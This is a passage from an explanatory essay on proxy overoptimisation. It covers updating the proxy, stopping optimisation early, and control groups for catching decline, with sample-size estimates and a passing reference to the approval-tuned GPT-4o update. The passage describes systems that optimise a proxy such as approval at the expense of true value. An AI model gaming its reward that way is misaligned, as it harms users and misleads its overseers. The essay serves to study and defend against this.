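The theorem that optimisation drives omitted features to their minimum applies to a fixed proxy, so a developer could keep changing the proxy. Neth describes a scheme from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell that calculates each feature's sensitivity, which is how much true value changes per unit of resources spent on it. The proxy then contains only the features with the highest and lowest sensitivity, and the others stay constant. As the system shifts resources from one to the other, the sensitivities change and the developer updates the proxy.

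In Neth's example, value is happiness plus beauty, and each extra unit of either takes twice as many resources as the one before. When happiness is 4 and beauty is 1, a small increase in happiness takes 2⁴/2¹ = 8 times as many resources as the same increase in beauty, so shifting resources from happiness to beauty raises the total. With more than two features, repeating this shift for whichever pair is furthest apart leads to the best achievable state, provided the compactness condition holds.

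Neth objects that developers use proxies because they cannot measure some features or true value, but the scheme requires them to measure both. The scheme also requires the system to hold all unmentioned features constant, which is difficult when nobody can measure them.

The objection is decisive where measurement is impossible, but measurement is often only slow or expensive. A support company cannot phone every customer, but it could phone a sample each month and change its proxy if the calls showed that approval no longer tracked solved problems. The reward repair method requires even less measurement, because its judges only have to say which of two runs is better. Neither approach is guaranteed to reach the best state, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's scheme is in theory, but both would correct a proxy before optimisation had taken it to an extreme, as long as people can recognise a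 bad result.

### Stopping early

The simplest option is to stop optimising when things start to get worse, then look for a better proxy. Neth calls this "chill optimization" and cites Karwowski and colleagues (2024), who suggest a similar strategy for reinforcement learning. Chill optimization requires much less information than Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's scheme, because the developer only has to know whether true value is rising or falling. In the overoptimisation experiments, the true reward usually rose before it fell, which suggests that this method could preserve most of the benefit.

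Neth considers the strategy plausible but doubts that developers can reliably tell when things are getting worse. The harm may appear late. A decline may have a cause other than the proxy, such as a natural disaster, and the proxy may even be helping while something else does more damage. The strategy can also do harm if value falls from the start, and it does not guarantee a good final result.

A randomised comparison is the best way to account for other causes. If the support company keeps a random group of customers on the old version, a bad week for the whole business will affect both groups, and the difference between them will show the new version's effect. The test has to compare solved problems rather than approval, or it will share the weakness of OpenAI's A/B test of the GPT-4o update.

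The number of customers the company needs to phone depends on how small a decline it wants to catch. Suppose the old version solves 75% of problems. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 60% at the usual 5% significance level, the company would need to phone about 150 customers in each group. To detect a fall to 72%, it would need about 3,400 in each. A company that can make only a few hundred calls will probably notice a large fall but could miss a slow decline for months, unless it compares each new version with the original instead of the previous one.

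A control group does not help with harm that appears years later. The developer then has to choose an earlier sign of trouble to rely on, and that sign is another proxy.
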